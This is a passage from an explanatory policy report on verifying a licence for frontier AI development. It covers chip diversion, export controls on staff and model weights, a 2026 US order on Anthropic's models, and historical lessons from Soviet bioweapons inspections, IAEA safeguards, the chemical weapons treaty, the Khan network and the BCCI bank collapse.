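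Each version requires different evidence. Smuggled chips would be missing from the data centres, so an inspector could test the smuggling claim by counting the hardware and comparing serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records. If the chips were all there, the inspector could clear Megaspeed of smuggling them but would still not know who had used them. Finding that out would require the data centres' customer files, and perhaps the customers' ownership records in Singapore or China. A regulator trying to trace an American developer's unlicensed training run through the same companies would need the same files.

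On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, so they need an export licence for American goods and will probably not get one. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* gives the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, which is not proof that they did so.

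One of the seven was Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. A person familiar with the matter said Apex had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion to rent computing capacity in the region, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The same person said such prepayments are common in the industry. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing. If the account is right, the payment shows a large rental relationship, which an ordinary customer would also have.

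### Staff and model weights

Regulators find it harder to track people and files than servers. American export law treats the release of controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that an American who shares controlled biological information with a Canadian colleague in a Manhattan office has, under the law, exported it to Canada. The government can demand the company's access logs and export licences, but if the colleague later moves to Toronto, those records won't show what she remembers.

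Such rules can also reduce safety. Many of the experts who test whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon are foreign nationals. Bloomfield and colleagues write that an export authorisation can take a month or more, while developers try to finish these tests in weeks. A company may therefore leave foreign experts out, which makes the tests worse. A development licence that restricted all research knowledge in this way could have the same effect, and would give developers another reason to divide their staff into compartments.

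Model weights move even faster. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under six minutes. The original stays in place, so the regulator can't detect the transfer by looking for a missing file. The developer's network logs may record it, but the regulator can't search the foreign server for further copies.

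The Biden administration added an export control on the weights of advanced models in January 2025, as part of a wider rule. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. When the Commerce Department wanted to restrict two models in June 2026, it wrote to their developer instead of relying on the control, which the administration formally removed that November.

### The June order to Anthropic

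On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States as well as those abroad (Fortune, 2026), including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone (University of Surrey, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

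A US official confirmed the letter, and Anthropic announced the shutdown. The reasons for these events are less clear because the government did not publish the order at the time. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the concern was a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for some cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The head of BIS later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

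The order shows that a state can act abroad without sending anyone there. Anthropic's managers were in the United States and had to obey, so users in every other country lost the models within hours. A licensing regulator could use the same power to order a parent company to shut down a foreign project that the regulator already knew about.

The government could not get the narrower result its letter described. An internet address may suggest which country a user is in, but it doesn't reveal the user's nationality, so a French engineer in Chicago looks like any other customer there. If a development licence distinguished between domestic and foreign chips, staff or users, developers would need to record which are which from the start. Otherwise the regulator might have to stop either everything or nothing.

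It is also unclear whether the order was lawful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether letting someone use a model on the developer's servers counts as an export. The user receives the model's answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves. Because the Commerce Department withdrew the requirement after 18 days, the episode gives little guidance on what a court would allow.

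### Would developers move to lenient countries?

Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity in a country because its rules are more convenient. Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as an example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and offered the service in Europe as well. European law might have prohibited the scanning, but it did not apply to scanning done in America. A developer could train a model in a country that does not require a development licence and sell it in one that does.

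Host countries may encourage this. Lancieri and colleagues describe how Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and how the jobs and exports they brought gave it a reason to go further while other EU countries bore the costs. The Atlantic Council found that spyware companies systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions at home. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used one to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales.

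No developer has yet had to decide whether to leave a country over a licence of the kind ControlAI proposes, so these comparisons are the best evidence available, and they are mixed. Lancieri and colleagues find that evasion is fairly rare even among companies with digital products, partly because firms expect governments to extend their laws abroad in response.

One way a country can restrain developers is to require proof of licensed development before anyone sells a model there, wherever it was trained. The larger the market, the more a developer loses by refusing. The requirement is a weaker restraint on a company that keeps its best model for internal research, and the country still needs foreign evidence to check the proof.

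Moving is also expensive. A large data centre is a fixed asset that the home state can seize, and Lancieri and colleagues argue that such assets make evasion costly or even impossible. But a developer can keep its existing data centre where it is and build the next one abroad, or rent one there for a year. Chip imports in South-East Asia grew while the companies behind the demand kept their headquarters in China, which suggests that demand for computing can shift quickly when a rule applies in one country and not in its neighbours.

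Chip supply is probably the strongest restraint at present. American export rules apply to many advanced chips made outside the United States, even after the chips are built into foreign servers. The Commerce Department has also said it may take measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. A small country hoping to attract unlicensed developers would risk losing the hardware they need.

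But only a few governments have this kind of influence. If Britain or Brazil introduced a development licence, it could ban unlicensed models from its market but could not cut off the chip supply of a developer that moved to Singapore. Other countries may also resist American control. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, quote a French government commission that thought President Biden's AI order would help reinforce "American dominance". They expect countries building their own AI industries, such as South Korea and Saudi Arabia, to be reluctant to join a system led by Washington.

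Frequent use of chip and model controls could further weaken the American advantage. After the June order, researchers at the University of Surrey compared AI with satellite navigation. The possibility of the United States denying others its GPS signal was enough to make Europe pay for Galileo and China build BeiDou. If countries respond to the controls by developing their own chips and models, American regulators will have less to withhold when they want to see a foreign data centre's records.

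## How did arms inspectors deal with compartmentalised weapons programmes?

Arms inspectors can rarely force a country to open its buildings by cutting off its supplies. They work abroad, mostly with the host country's consent, and look for programmes that few participants know in full. The Soviet Union, for example, used civilian institutes as cover for a biological weapons programme for nearly two decades, and Iraq tried to build a nuclear bomb while international inspectors were visiting its declared reactors. Inspectors learned the extent of the Iraqi programme only after Iraq had lost a war, and they never saw the military side of the Soviet one.

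### Biopreparat's civilian cover

Around 1970 the Soviet leadership decided to use the new technique of genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). Another edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which also gave the new laboratories a plausible reason to exist. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military laboratories.

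The Soviet Union guarded its biological weapons programme even more closely than its nuclear weapons. It had signed a treaty in April 1972 banning biological weapons, so it could not admit the programme existed. Anyone who worked on the programme needed a special "F clearance". Biopreparat's managers did not rank high enough to learn how the leadership made decisions about the weapons. Some scientists learned the aims and code names of the research from military colleagues, at work or in casual conversation.

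The KGB also justified the work to staff by falsely claiming that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a co-author interviewed had attended KGB briefings where they heard this claim. The United States had in fact ended its programme in 1969, and in August 1972 it let a Soviet delegation visit some of the former laboratories. Senior intelligence officers probably knew the claim was false. If an inspector had questioned the staff, those without clearance could sincerely have said their institute was civilian, and those with clearance might have thought it patriotic to lie.

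Most of this history comes from the civilian side. The official documents are still secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

### A treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work for peaceful and protective purposes, such as making vaccines. It created no inspectorate and did not require members to declare their laboratories. A member that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members later agreed to exchange annual reports, but nobody checked them.

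Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. By the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had collected a good deal of worrying intelligence, but their leaders did not confront Moscow until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, dates his defection to late October 1989.

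According to Wright's (2001) Guardian obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*, Pasechnik described a network of secret laboratories with several thousand staff, working on agents such as anthrax, plague and the Ebola virus. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher took this information directly to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. But even as an institute director, Pasechnik knew only part of the programme. Western governments got a better overview when Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy chief, defected in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard*, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

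### What the visitors saw

In 1990 Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat. The fullest public account is *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits on both sides. Kelly explains that the governments first spent months negotiating the length of the visits, the size of the team and the conditions of access. The Soviet authorities used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

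The team visited four institutes in January 1991, chosen because Pasechnik knew them well. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and of chambers for testing germs in aerosol form. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said a milling machine was for grinding salt.

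These incidents were suspicious but did not amount to proof, because much of the equipment could also have been used in medicine or agriculture. The smallpox admission shows why inspectors try to speak to people at several levels, since technicians may not have been told the cover story that senior officials have rehearsed.

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain formalised the visits. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that their communiqué promised unlimited access, samples, interviews and recordings. But detailed rules agreed the following May restricted sampling and recording, and introduced managed access, which lets the host protect sensitive information during an inspection.

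Western teams visited four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994. The agreement counted visits by site, so the parties had to decide where one site ended and another began. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, other suspect organisations occupied the same grounds. Russia treated each legal entity as a separate site and offered to open a neighbouring one only if the visitors gave up a visit elsewhere. A developer could create the same difficulty for a licensing regulator by putting neighbouring data centres into separate subsidiaries.

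At three of the sites, Kelly's teams found signs of weapons work since 1975, including hardened buildings for large-scale production and space for weapon-filling lines. Kelly concludes that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places they covered and provided evidence that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty until 1991. But they produced no "smoking gun" and could not establish whether Russia had since stopped. No Western team entered the military laboratories, which had run the core of the programme. Kelly was a British government adviser and the teams' reports remain classified, so outsiders cannot check his judgement against them. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during the first visits, confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

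Kelly also thinks managed access failed because Russia cooperated too little. Visitors can accept being kept out of some rooms if the host has given a full and credible account of its past activities. Russia had not given one, and every restriction made the visitors more suspicious.

The Western governments were trying to resolve a suspicion about Russia, but Russia insisted on visiting Western sites in return. In early 1994 Russian teams went to two sites of the American drug company Pfizer, which was worried about its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The three-country process petered out in 1996. Kelly writes that hostility from Pfizer and later from the industry's trade association contributed to the American decision in July 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the treaty. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002)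 describes how American diplomats demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate that December. The conference adjourned without agreement.

### Iraq's declared and undeclared work

Nuclear inspectors had far more authority on paper. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then count and weigh the material, take samples and check cameras and seals.

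This system is good at finding false statements about declared material. Suppose a plant declares 100 containers of uranium and its operator has secretly removed uranium from ten of them. An inspector who measures 20 containers at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

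Iraq did much of its secret work in places inspectors did not look, including buildings next to those they regularly visited. The IAEA could in theory ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to look for an undeclared facility. An article in the IAEA's bulletin later called it a mistake "of the whole community" not to look for signs that a state was deceiving the system.

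Negotiators left this gap around 1970, partly on purpose, and Baker collects several explanations from the literature. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret plant, and thought most countries incapable of building one. They also lacked good detection methods, and few governments would have let inspectors roam freely.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the ceasefire terms in Security Council Resolution 687 of April 1991 gave the IAEA a new mandate for immediate inspections, the destruction of weapons facilities and long-term monitoring in Iraq (Dillon and Baute, *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*). Iraq also faced severe economic sanctions until it complied.

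In June 1991 inspectors acting on American intelligence caught up with lorries leaving a site near Fallujah. Iraqi guards fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed the cargo, which included parts of calutrons. These machines use huge magnets to separate the uranium needed for a bomb from ordinary uranium. The United States had used them in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people expected anyone to build them again. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July. Photographs in the IAEA Bulletin (1992) show the magnet poles and an enrichment complex planned at Ash Sharqat. That September another team seized bomb design documents in Baghdad. When the inspectors refused to give them back, Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for four days.

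Even with these powers, the inspectors did not uncover everything. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal and handed over a large store of documents, which it claimed he had hidden on his farm. The new information revealed a "crash programme" begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq had planned to take the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel, which the IAEA regularly inspected, and turn it into a single bomb before the inspectors could react. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the work.

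The inspectors had been in Iraq for more than four years without learning of this plan, even though they had correctly accounted for the material it involved. An accurate inventory could show where the fuel was on the day they checked it, but not what Iraq meant to do with it the following month. Counting a developer's chips likewise doesn't show how the developer plans to use them.

*L'AIEA en Iraq* (Dillon, 2002) reports that by October 1997 the IAEA had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme and saw no sign that Iraq had made a weapon. Inspectors left in December 1998, before American and British air strikes, and returned in late 2002. As the IAEA reported to the Security Council, they then tested rivers, canals and lakes for radioactive traces and interviewed scientists, mostly at their workplaces during unannounced inspections, which helped them judge how complete Iraq's declarations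 were. They found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American government did not believe them and invaded in March 2003, but its own search teams later reached the same conclusion.

### How nuclear inspectors began to test completeness

After 1991, the IAEA first made more use of its existing powers. It asked for the designs of new facilities earlier and began taking environmental samples at declared sites. To go further, it needed new agreements, and in 1997 its members approved a template for them, the Model Additional Protocol. A state adopts the protocol in addition to its existing safeguards agreement.

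| | Safeguards agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also mines, closed facilities, other buildings on nuclear sites, and research and equipment manufacture that use no nuclear material |
| Where inspectors can go | Declared facilities; elsewhere only by special inspection | Also the newly declared places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and other locations to take samples |
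| What they can do with a tip | Ask questions, with little power to investigate | Ask for access to the suspected location and take samples there |

Wider declarations help even when a state lies, because a state that has to explain a purchase in detail gives inspectors more to compare with other records. Baker gives the example of Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite. It told the IAEA that the barite was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Deliveries stopped after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor.

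Environmental sampling lets inspectors look for undeclared activity. They wipe a cloth over a wall or a machine and send it to a laboratory, where analysts look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The proportions of different isotopes, which are variants of the same element, can show whether someone has enriched the uranium. Particles are hard to remove completely, so a cleaned building may still contain traces of past activity. In Iran, the IAEA used its powers under the protocol to sample three suspected sites. Other governments had told it about at least some of them. It found processed uranium at all three, which Iran struggled to explain.

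Inspectors usually learn where to look from outside sources. Baker finds that tips from national intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret facilities. But such tips may be wrong or politically motivated, and an accusation based on them alone would not be credible. If inspectors can take their own samples, other governments do not have to rely on the accuser's word.

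Each state has to adopt the protocol separately. A state that cannot give access to a suspected location outside its declared sites need only make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspectors at a neighbouring place or in some other way. Baker knows of no state that has secretly built a plant to make or process nuclear fuel while under the protocol. But under the older agreements alone, inspectors failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, the last a customer of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Few states with the protocol have tried to build a bomb, so its good record is weak evidence that it works.

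The IAEA is cautious about concluding that a state has declared all its nuclear material and activities. In 2021, 132 states had both a safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, and the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of them had any undeclared material or activities.

### How a challenge inspection would work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for inspectors and an explicit way to investigate beyond what a state declares. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which had carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. In these routine inspections, the OPCW checks a state's declarations with that state's cooperation.

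A member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* calls this the convention's most significant feature. The treaty sets out these steps:

1. The requesting state tells the OPCW which site it suspects and which breach it has in mind.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop an abusive or frivolous request. Blocking it takes a three-quarters majority, as Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out, so at least 31 states must vote against the inspection.
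3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It has to take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and record the vehicles that leave.
4. The two sides negotiate the exact boundary of the site and what the inspectors may see. The host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.
5. The inspectors can stay inside for up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.
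6. They report their findings to the council, which discusses whether the state broke the treaty and what to do about it. It also considers whether the accuser abused the right to ask.

At the fourth step, the host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and limit sample analysis to checking whether banned chemicals are present. If it doesn't want to open every room, it can let the inspectors choose some at random. When it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden part isn't used for chemical weapons.

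Nuclear inspectors have used similar methods on deployed weapons. Under the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads. Baker describes how inspectors could count the objects under the cover without seeing their design. This worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads. A cover would be less useful if inspectors had to find out what an object had been used for.

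### Why nobody has asked for one

In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection. The United States publicly accused Iran for years of violating the convention, but never requested an inspection to test its claim. By 2002, some officials and analysts were warning that the right to request one would lose its credibility unless a state used it soon.

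A state that accuses another takes several risks. It may have to reveal how it obtained its information. The accused state can have about five days between the first notice and the inspectors' entry, which may be enough time to move the evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, a guilty state can claim that they have cleared it. The accused state may also respond with its own request, as Russia did when it demanded return visits.

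Strong evidence that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons in the war seemed to warrant a challenge inspection, but other states and the UN set up special fact-finding missions instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden 2020) examined what a request might involve and called it "uncharted territory". Trapp thinks the OPCW handled compliance problems well until the attacks in Syria, which split its governing bodies along geopolitical lines. The OPCW's council normally needs two-thirds of its members, or 28 votes, to decide a matter of substance, so a state with enough allies on the council may be able to block a finding against it, even though it can't easily prevent an inspection.

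The unused right to request inspections may still deter some states from cheating. Nobody can measure this, because a state that decided not to build a secret plant would leave no trace of the decision. But an AI licence that relied on similar inspections, as several proposals do, would need someone willing to request them. A national regulator is better placed than a foreign government because it can inspect companies at home routinely, without accusing anyone, and can choose some sites at random.

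### What carries over to AI

Baker's study examines which parts of nuclear verification could work for AI, focusing on large models trained with thousands of specialised chips. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, but the paper does not necessarily represent the company's views.

The most useful parallel is accounting for a scarce input. A state needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, so inspectors track these materials instead of every physicist. A frontier training run needs many advanced chips, which a verifier could count and identify by serial number. Chips are easier to track in one way, because a few companies make them, while uranium comes from many more sources.

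Nuclear inspectors check both governments and private companies, as AI verifiers would have to. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear power facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker therefore thinks states might accept similar disclosures about data centres. He roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. The IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

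Environmental sampling has no obvious equivalent for AI training. Inspectors can swab walls for particles left by uranium enrichment, but a training run leaves no such residue. Its main traces are files and logs, which the developer can delete or edit. Baker proposes building the trace into the hardware, for instance with a tamper-evident record of each chip's activity, though someone would have to develop such a system first.

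Baker counts lawful uses as a similarity between nuclear technology and AI, since the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. The similarity is limited because an inspector can measure how highly a sample of uranium is enriched, and few civilian activities need weapons-grade material. The same chip can train both licensed and unlicensed models, and inspecting it when idle will not show which it has trained. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where Kelly's teams found fermenters and test chambers and then had to argue about their purpose.

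Verification can also expose secrets. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a container of uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge, but a verifier checking what a chip computed may need to see some of the code, data or model that the developer most wants to protect. Baker considers it unclear whether verification could protect AI secrets as well as nuclear ones, and thinks the answer depends on unfinished research.

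Even so, Baker is cautiously optimistic. If researchers develop private and affordable ways to check chips, and governments start with a modest system that they can easily extend, most of the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors, later covered all declared facilities, and then gained powers to look for undeclared ones.

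Starting small, however, left a gap that several states exploited during the roughly 20 years between the first safeguards agreements of the early 1970s and the discovery of Iraq's programme. Afterwards, the IAEA could quickly adopt improvements that its existing agreements allowed, but those that needed new ratifications took years and still don't apply everywhere. A legislature writing an AI licence could avoid this delay by giving the regulator the power to investigate undeclared sites and projects from the start, even if the regulator at first had enough staff to inspect only a few.

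## How have regulators followed activity that crosses borders?

Even a regulator with wide powers at home needs help to use them abroad. Governments have faced this problem in cases concerning submarines, uranium centrifuges and an international bank. In each case, the people involved spread their work over several countries, and no authority both knew about all of it and had the power to act.

### German submarines from a Dutch office

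The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred the German navy from having submarines. Its naval clauses, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, required Germany to surrender its submarines or break them up. Article 191 prohibited building or acquiring new ones "in Germany", even for commercial purposes, but did not mention German engineers who designed submarines for foreign customers in another country.

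In July 1922 three German shipyards founded Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS), Dutch for "engineering office for shipbuilding". The German naval ministry put money into it in 1925, according to *The Inter-War Years*, and the staff moved from Kiel to The Hague the same year. The Netherlands had been neutral in the war and had not signed the Treaty of Versailles, so it had no duty to enforce the treaty.

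IvS designed submarines that foreign yards built, including two in Rotterdam for Turkey, one in Cádiz, Spain, and several in Finland. A small submarine built in Finland was the prototype for the first type that Germany later produced for itself. Scherff's *Annotated table of contents of a history of the German navy* also lists the training of German submarine crews in Spain and Finland.

Admiral Erich Raeder, who commanded the navy from 1928, told American interrogators in 1945 that the submarines were developed "not in Germany and not in the Navy, but in Holland". According to the Holocaust History Project's *International Military Tribunal "Blue Series," Vol. 2, p. 325* (1998), he agreed that the navy had tried to keep to the letter of the treaty while avoiding its limits. This overstates the navy's compliance, because another article obliged Germany to stop its citizens from giving naval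 instruction abroad. But the design work, which mattered most, seems to have stayed within the wording of Article 191.

The Allies knew some of this at the time. In August 1926 the New Zealand Herald (1926) relayed London press reports that Germany had destroyed all its old submarines under Allied supervision. The same reports said that German firms could lawfully supply submarine parts from neutral countries, and that a disarmament commission had alerted five governments to German plans to have submarines built for Holland. Allied inspectors could confirm there were no submarines in Germany, but they had no right to search an office in The Hague. They stopped work in Germany itself in January 1927.

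German ministers would not have been much help to them. Scherff, a military historian and general, writes that the early preparations took place "behind the back of the Reich Government". Captain Walter Lohmann, who was in charge of much of the secret funding, lost his position after journalists discovered in 1927 that he had put navy money into a film company. From 1928 the government tacitly approved the secret work but still hid it from parliament.

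In June 1935 Britain accepted a new German fleet that could include submarines. Germany put its first submarine into service less than two weeks later, because it already had tested designs, trained crews and a stock of parts.

An AI licensing rule that applied only to training on a country's own territory would have the same gap as Article 191. IvS would clearly have breached a rule that also covered foreign subsidiaries, because German yards owned it, but the Allies would still have needed Dutch permission to inspect it.

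### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch supplier of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate the isotope used in reactors and bombs, and a weapons programme requires thousands of them. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

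Libya's order was the most ambitious, covering parts for about 10,000 centrifuges. The network divided the work so that hardly any supplier made anything obviously meant for a nuclear plant.

| Place | Work for the network | What a local official could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | A factory machined precision aluminium parts | An engineering company with an export customer in Dubai |
| Turkey | Workshops assembled motors and power supplies, partly from European components | Ordinary trade in electrical equipment |
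| South Africa | An engineering firm built the pipework that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges | A large steel piping and vacuum system |
| Switzerland and Germany | Engineers and traders gave technical advice and arranged purchases | Consultants travelling abroad, exports of machine tools |
| Dubai | Trading companies collected the goods and sent them on | Crates of machine parts passing through a port |

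Malaysian police later accepted that the factory's managers believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no general law on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses until 2010, so its customs officers had little reason to ask what the parts were for. If an official in Dubai had asked, he or she would have found a Malaysian invoice for machine parts, which was accurate but incomplete. Somebody could recognise a centrifuge plant only by considering the aluminium parts, the motors and the pipework together.

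American and British intelligence agencies had followed Khan's network for years and had sources inside it. In October 2003 they had the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Libya, diverted to an Italian port, where inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory. Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in December it announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. It then told the IAEA what it had bought and from whom. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

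Libya's cooperation revealed a good deal that the seizure had not. The inspectors had missed another container of centrifuge parts from the same ship. The IAEA reported that this container reached Libya in March 2004 and that the agency learned of it from Libya. South African police found the pipework that September, packed in eleven shipping containers.

### What Resolution 1540 requires

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It binds every UN member, including those that have not signed a treaty on the subject. States may not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must make it a crime for such actors to produce or acquire them. States must also secure sensitive materials and control exports, goods in transit, brokers and the financing of the trade.

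If these duties had applied in 2001, Malaysia would have needed an export control law, and the factory might have had to name the final user of its parts. The network would presumably have named a company in Dubai. A Malaysian licensing officer would then have needed an honest and well-informed answer from Dubai to discover the lie. The resolution calls on states to cooperate against trafficking but does not require them to share their export files.

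No one inspects compliance with the resolution. A Security Council committee collects reports from governments and compares them with a long list of possible measures. By 2022, more than 180 of the 193 UN members had reported at least once. The committee can therefore say which countries claim to have an export control law, but it does not investigate violations and cannot send inspectors to check whether customs officers apply the law. The resolution requires "appropriate effective" controls but defines neither word.

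The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under the lawful authority of a state, but Khan ran a state laboratory. Pakistan maintained that he had acted alone, though many outside investigators doubt that the army could have failed to notice such large exports. If officials did approve them, the resolution's provisions on non-state actors would not clearly apply.

A similar resolution for AI could require every country to ban unlicensed training and keep a register of large computing sites. That would remove the excuse that the Dutch had in the 1920s and the Malaysians had in 2003. But a country could formally comply by creating a register and never updating it.

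### The bank that no one supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), founded in 1972, grew to operate in about 70 countries. Its holding company, in Luxembourg, owned two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Managers ran both largely from London.

Each of BCCI's supervisors had a reason to think another was mainly responsible. BCCI was legally based in Luxembourg but did almost none of its business there, and Luxembourg's small authority could not follow a worldwide group. BCCI's managers and many of its branches were in Britain, yet the Bank of England treated it as a Luxembourg bank and relied heavily on Luxembourg's supervision. The Cayman authorities had few staff and strict secrecy laws. Officials in the other countries saw only their local branches.

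For years the group also had two auditors, Ernst & Whinney for the Luxembourg bank and Price Waterhouse for the Cayman one, so neither could easily follow a loan from one set of books to the other. Ernst & Whinney objected in the mid-1980s, and from 1987 Price Waterhouse audited the whole group. At about the same time, supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland began to meet as a "college", and others joined later.

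These changes helped, but Price Waterhouse did not set out the fraud in a report to the Bank of England until June 1991. Regulators in several countries closed the bank on 5 July. BCCI's managers had invented loans and deposits to cover losses, kept the real files separately and used affiliated Cayman companies outside the group's accounts. The bank was therefore compartmentalised as well as international, and an auditor who could see both sets of official books still had to discover that unofficial ones existed.

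Bank supervisors already had a principle that should have prevented much of this. Since 1983 the Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, had recommended consolidated supervision, meaning that one authority examines a banking group's worldwide business as a single whole. After BCCI the committee turned the principle into four minimum standards, published in 1992:

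1. A home authority that is capable of consolidated supervision must supervise every international bank.
2. A bank needs the consent of both its home authority and the host country's before it opens an office abroad.
3. The home authority must have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host country finds that a bank or its home authority does not meet these standards, it can restrict the bank's operations or refuse to let it in.

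The committee cannot make law, but governments put similar rules into their own laws. An American law of December 1991 made a foreign bank's entry depend on whether its home country supervised it comprehensively. An EU directive of 1995 required a bank to have its head office in the country where it was registered, and required regulators to refuse a licence if the structure of the bank's group would prevent effective supervision.

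Consolidated supervision still depends on the home authority's ability to carry it out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Iceland's small regulator had a clear legal duty to supervise banks whose combined assets had reached roughly ten times the country's annual output, but it did not have enough staff to do so.

The most useful parts of banking supervision for an AI licence are the home regulator's responsibility for the whole group and the host's right to refuse. A regulator could then withhold a licence because a developer's structure made supervision impossible, without having to prove that the developer chose it in bad faith. But host countries have less control over foreign data centres than over foreign banks, and less information about them. A foreign bank needs a local banking licence to take deposits, and the local supervisor builds up a file on it, while a foreign data centre may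 need only planning permission and an electricity connection.

### A developer in three countries

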